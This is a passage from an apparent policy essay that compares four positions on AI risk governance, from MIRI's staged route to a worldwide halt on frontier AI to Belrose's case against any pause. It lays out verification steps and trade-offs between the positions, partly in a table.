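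Like plans to pause later, holding a halt in reserve could fail because nobody recognises when to act. Leaders may also take more risks if they believe they can still stop. If MIRI is right about the danger, a government that prepared to halt but waited too long would be no safer from superintelligence than one that had done nothing.

### MIRI's staged route

Critics have some reason to call MIRI's planning all-or-nothing. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that "nothing less than this" would save humanity from misaligned AI. But it does not expect governments to agree to a shutdown in one step. Scher and colleagues point out that countries have usually approached arms control gradually, and that small steps are possible before anyone is ready for the full agreement.

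In the route described in MIRI's summary, the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would begin to track AI chips and research at home, share some information, and develop ways to verify an agreement.

Next, senior officials would set up secure channels with one another. The two governments would regularly disclose what their most important AI systems could do and what hardware they had, and notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits on training, test the inspections together, and turn the result into a binding agreement. Other countries would join, and members would try to persuade those that refused.

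By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents, which resembles part of the second stage. They had not agreed to declare their chips, so that stage is far from complete, and they could easily go no further.

A participant in the 2023 debate argued, in a reply to *AI pause will likely backfire*, that an immediate pause would have been impossible to monitor even if most parties had agreed to it, and that a promise by one company or country would not have been credible. Building the tools first also answers this objection, because governments with working inspections could at least discover whether a promise was being kept.

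So the route is gradual even though the goal is not. The early stages would reduce some other dangers, such as a war started by a misunderstood cyberattack. But on MIRI's premise, they improve *p* more than *F* in the earlier expected-value model.

### The four positions compared

In the table, "half achieved" means that governments or developers do some of what a position requires and then stop, or that their agreement collapses. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, and supporters of each position might dispute them.

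| Position | What it needs | What remains if it is half achieved | What it gives up meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide halt (MIRI) | American and Chinese consent, inspectors who find almost every large cluster, and limits on research that last for decades | Some delay, chip registers and experienced inspectors; on MIRI's premise, catastrophe comes later | The benefits of stronger AI, some freedom of research, and newer models for alignment researchers to study |
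| A joint slowdown (AI Futures Project) | The same two governments, regulators who can recognise a dangerous model, and leaders willing to destroy chips if the deal fails | Published safety research and monitored datacentres, but also many more chips and a stock of banned algorithms | Company secrets, much of America's lead, and faster growth |
| Open interpretability research while AI advances (Amodei) | Tools that find hidden faults in time, and companies that act on what they find | Tools that catch some faults, and perhaps evidence that persuades governments to stop; also a risk of false reassurance | Some secrecy about how to improve models, and time if the tools arrive late |
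| No pause (Belrose) | Alignment that developers can achieve by trial and error, without a fatal early mistake | Fixes for the faults that researchers can detect and measure | The chance to stop before an irreversible mistake, and perhaps the ability to impose a halt later |
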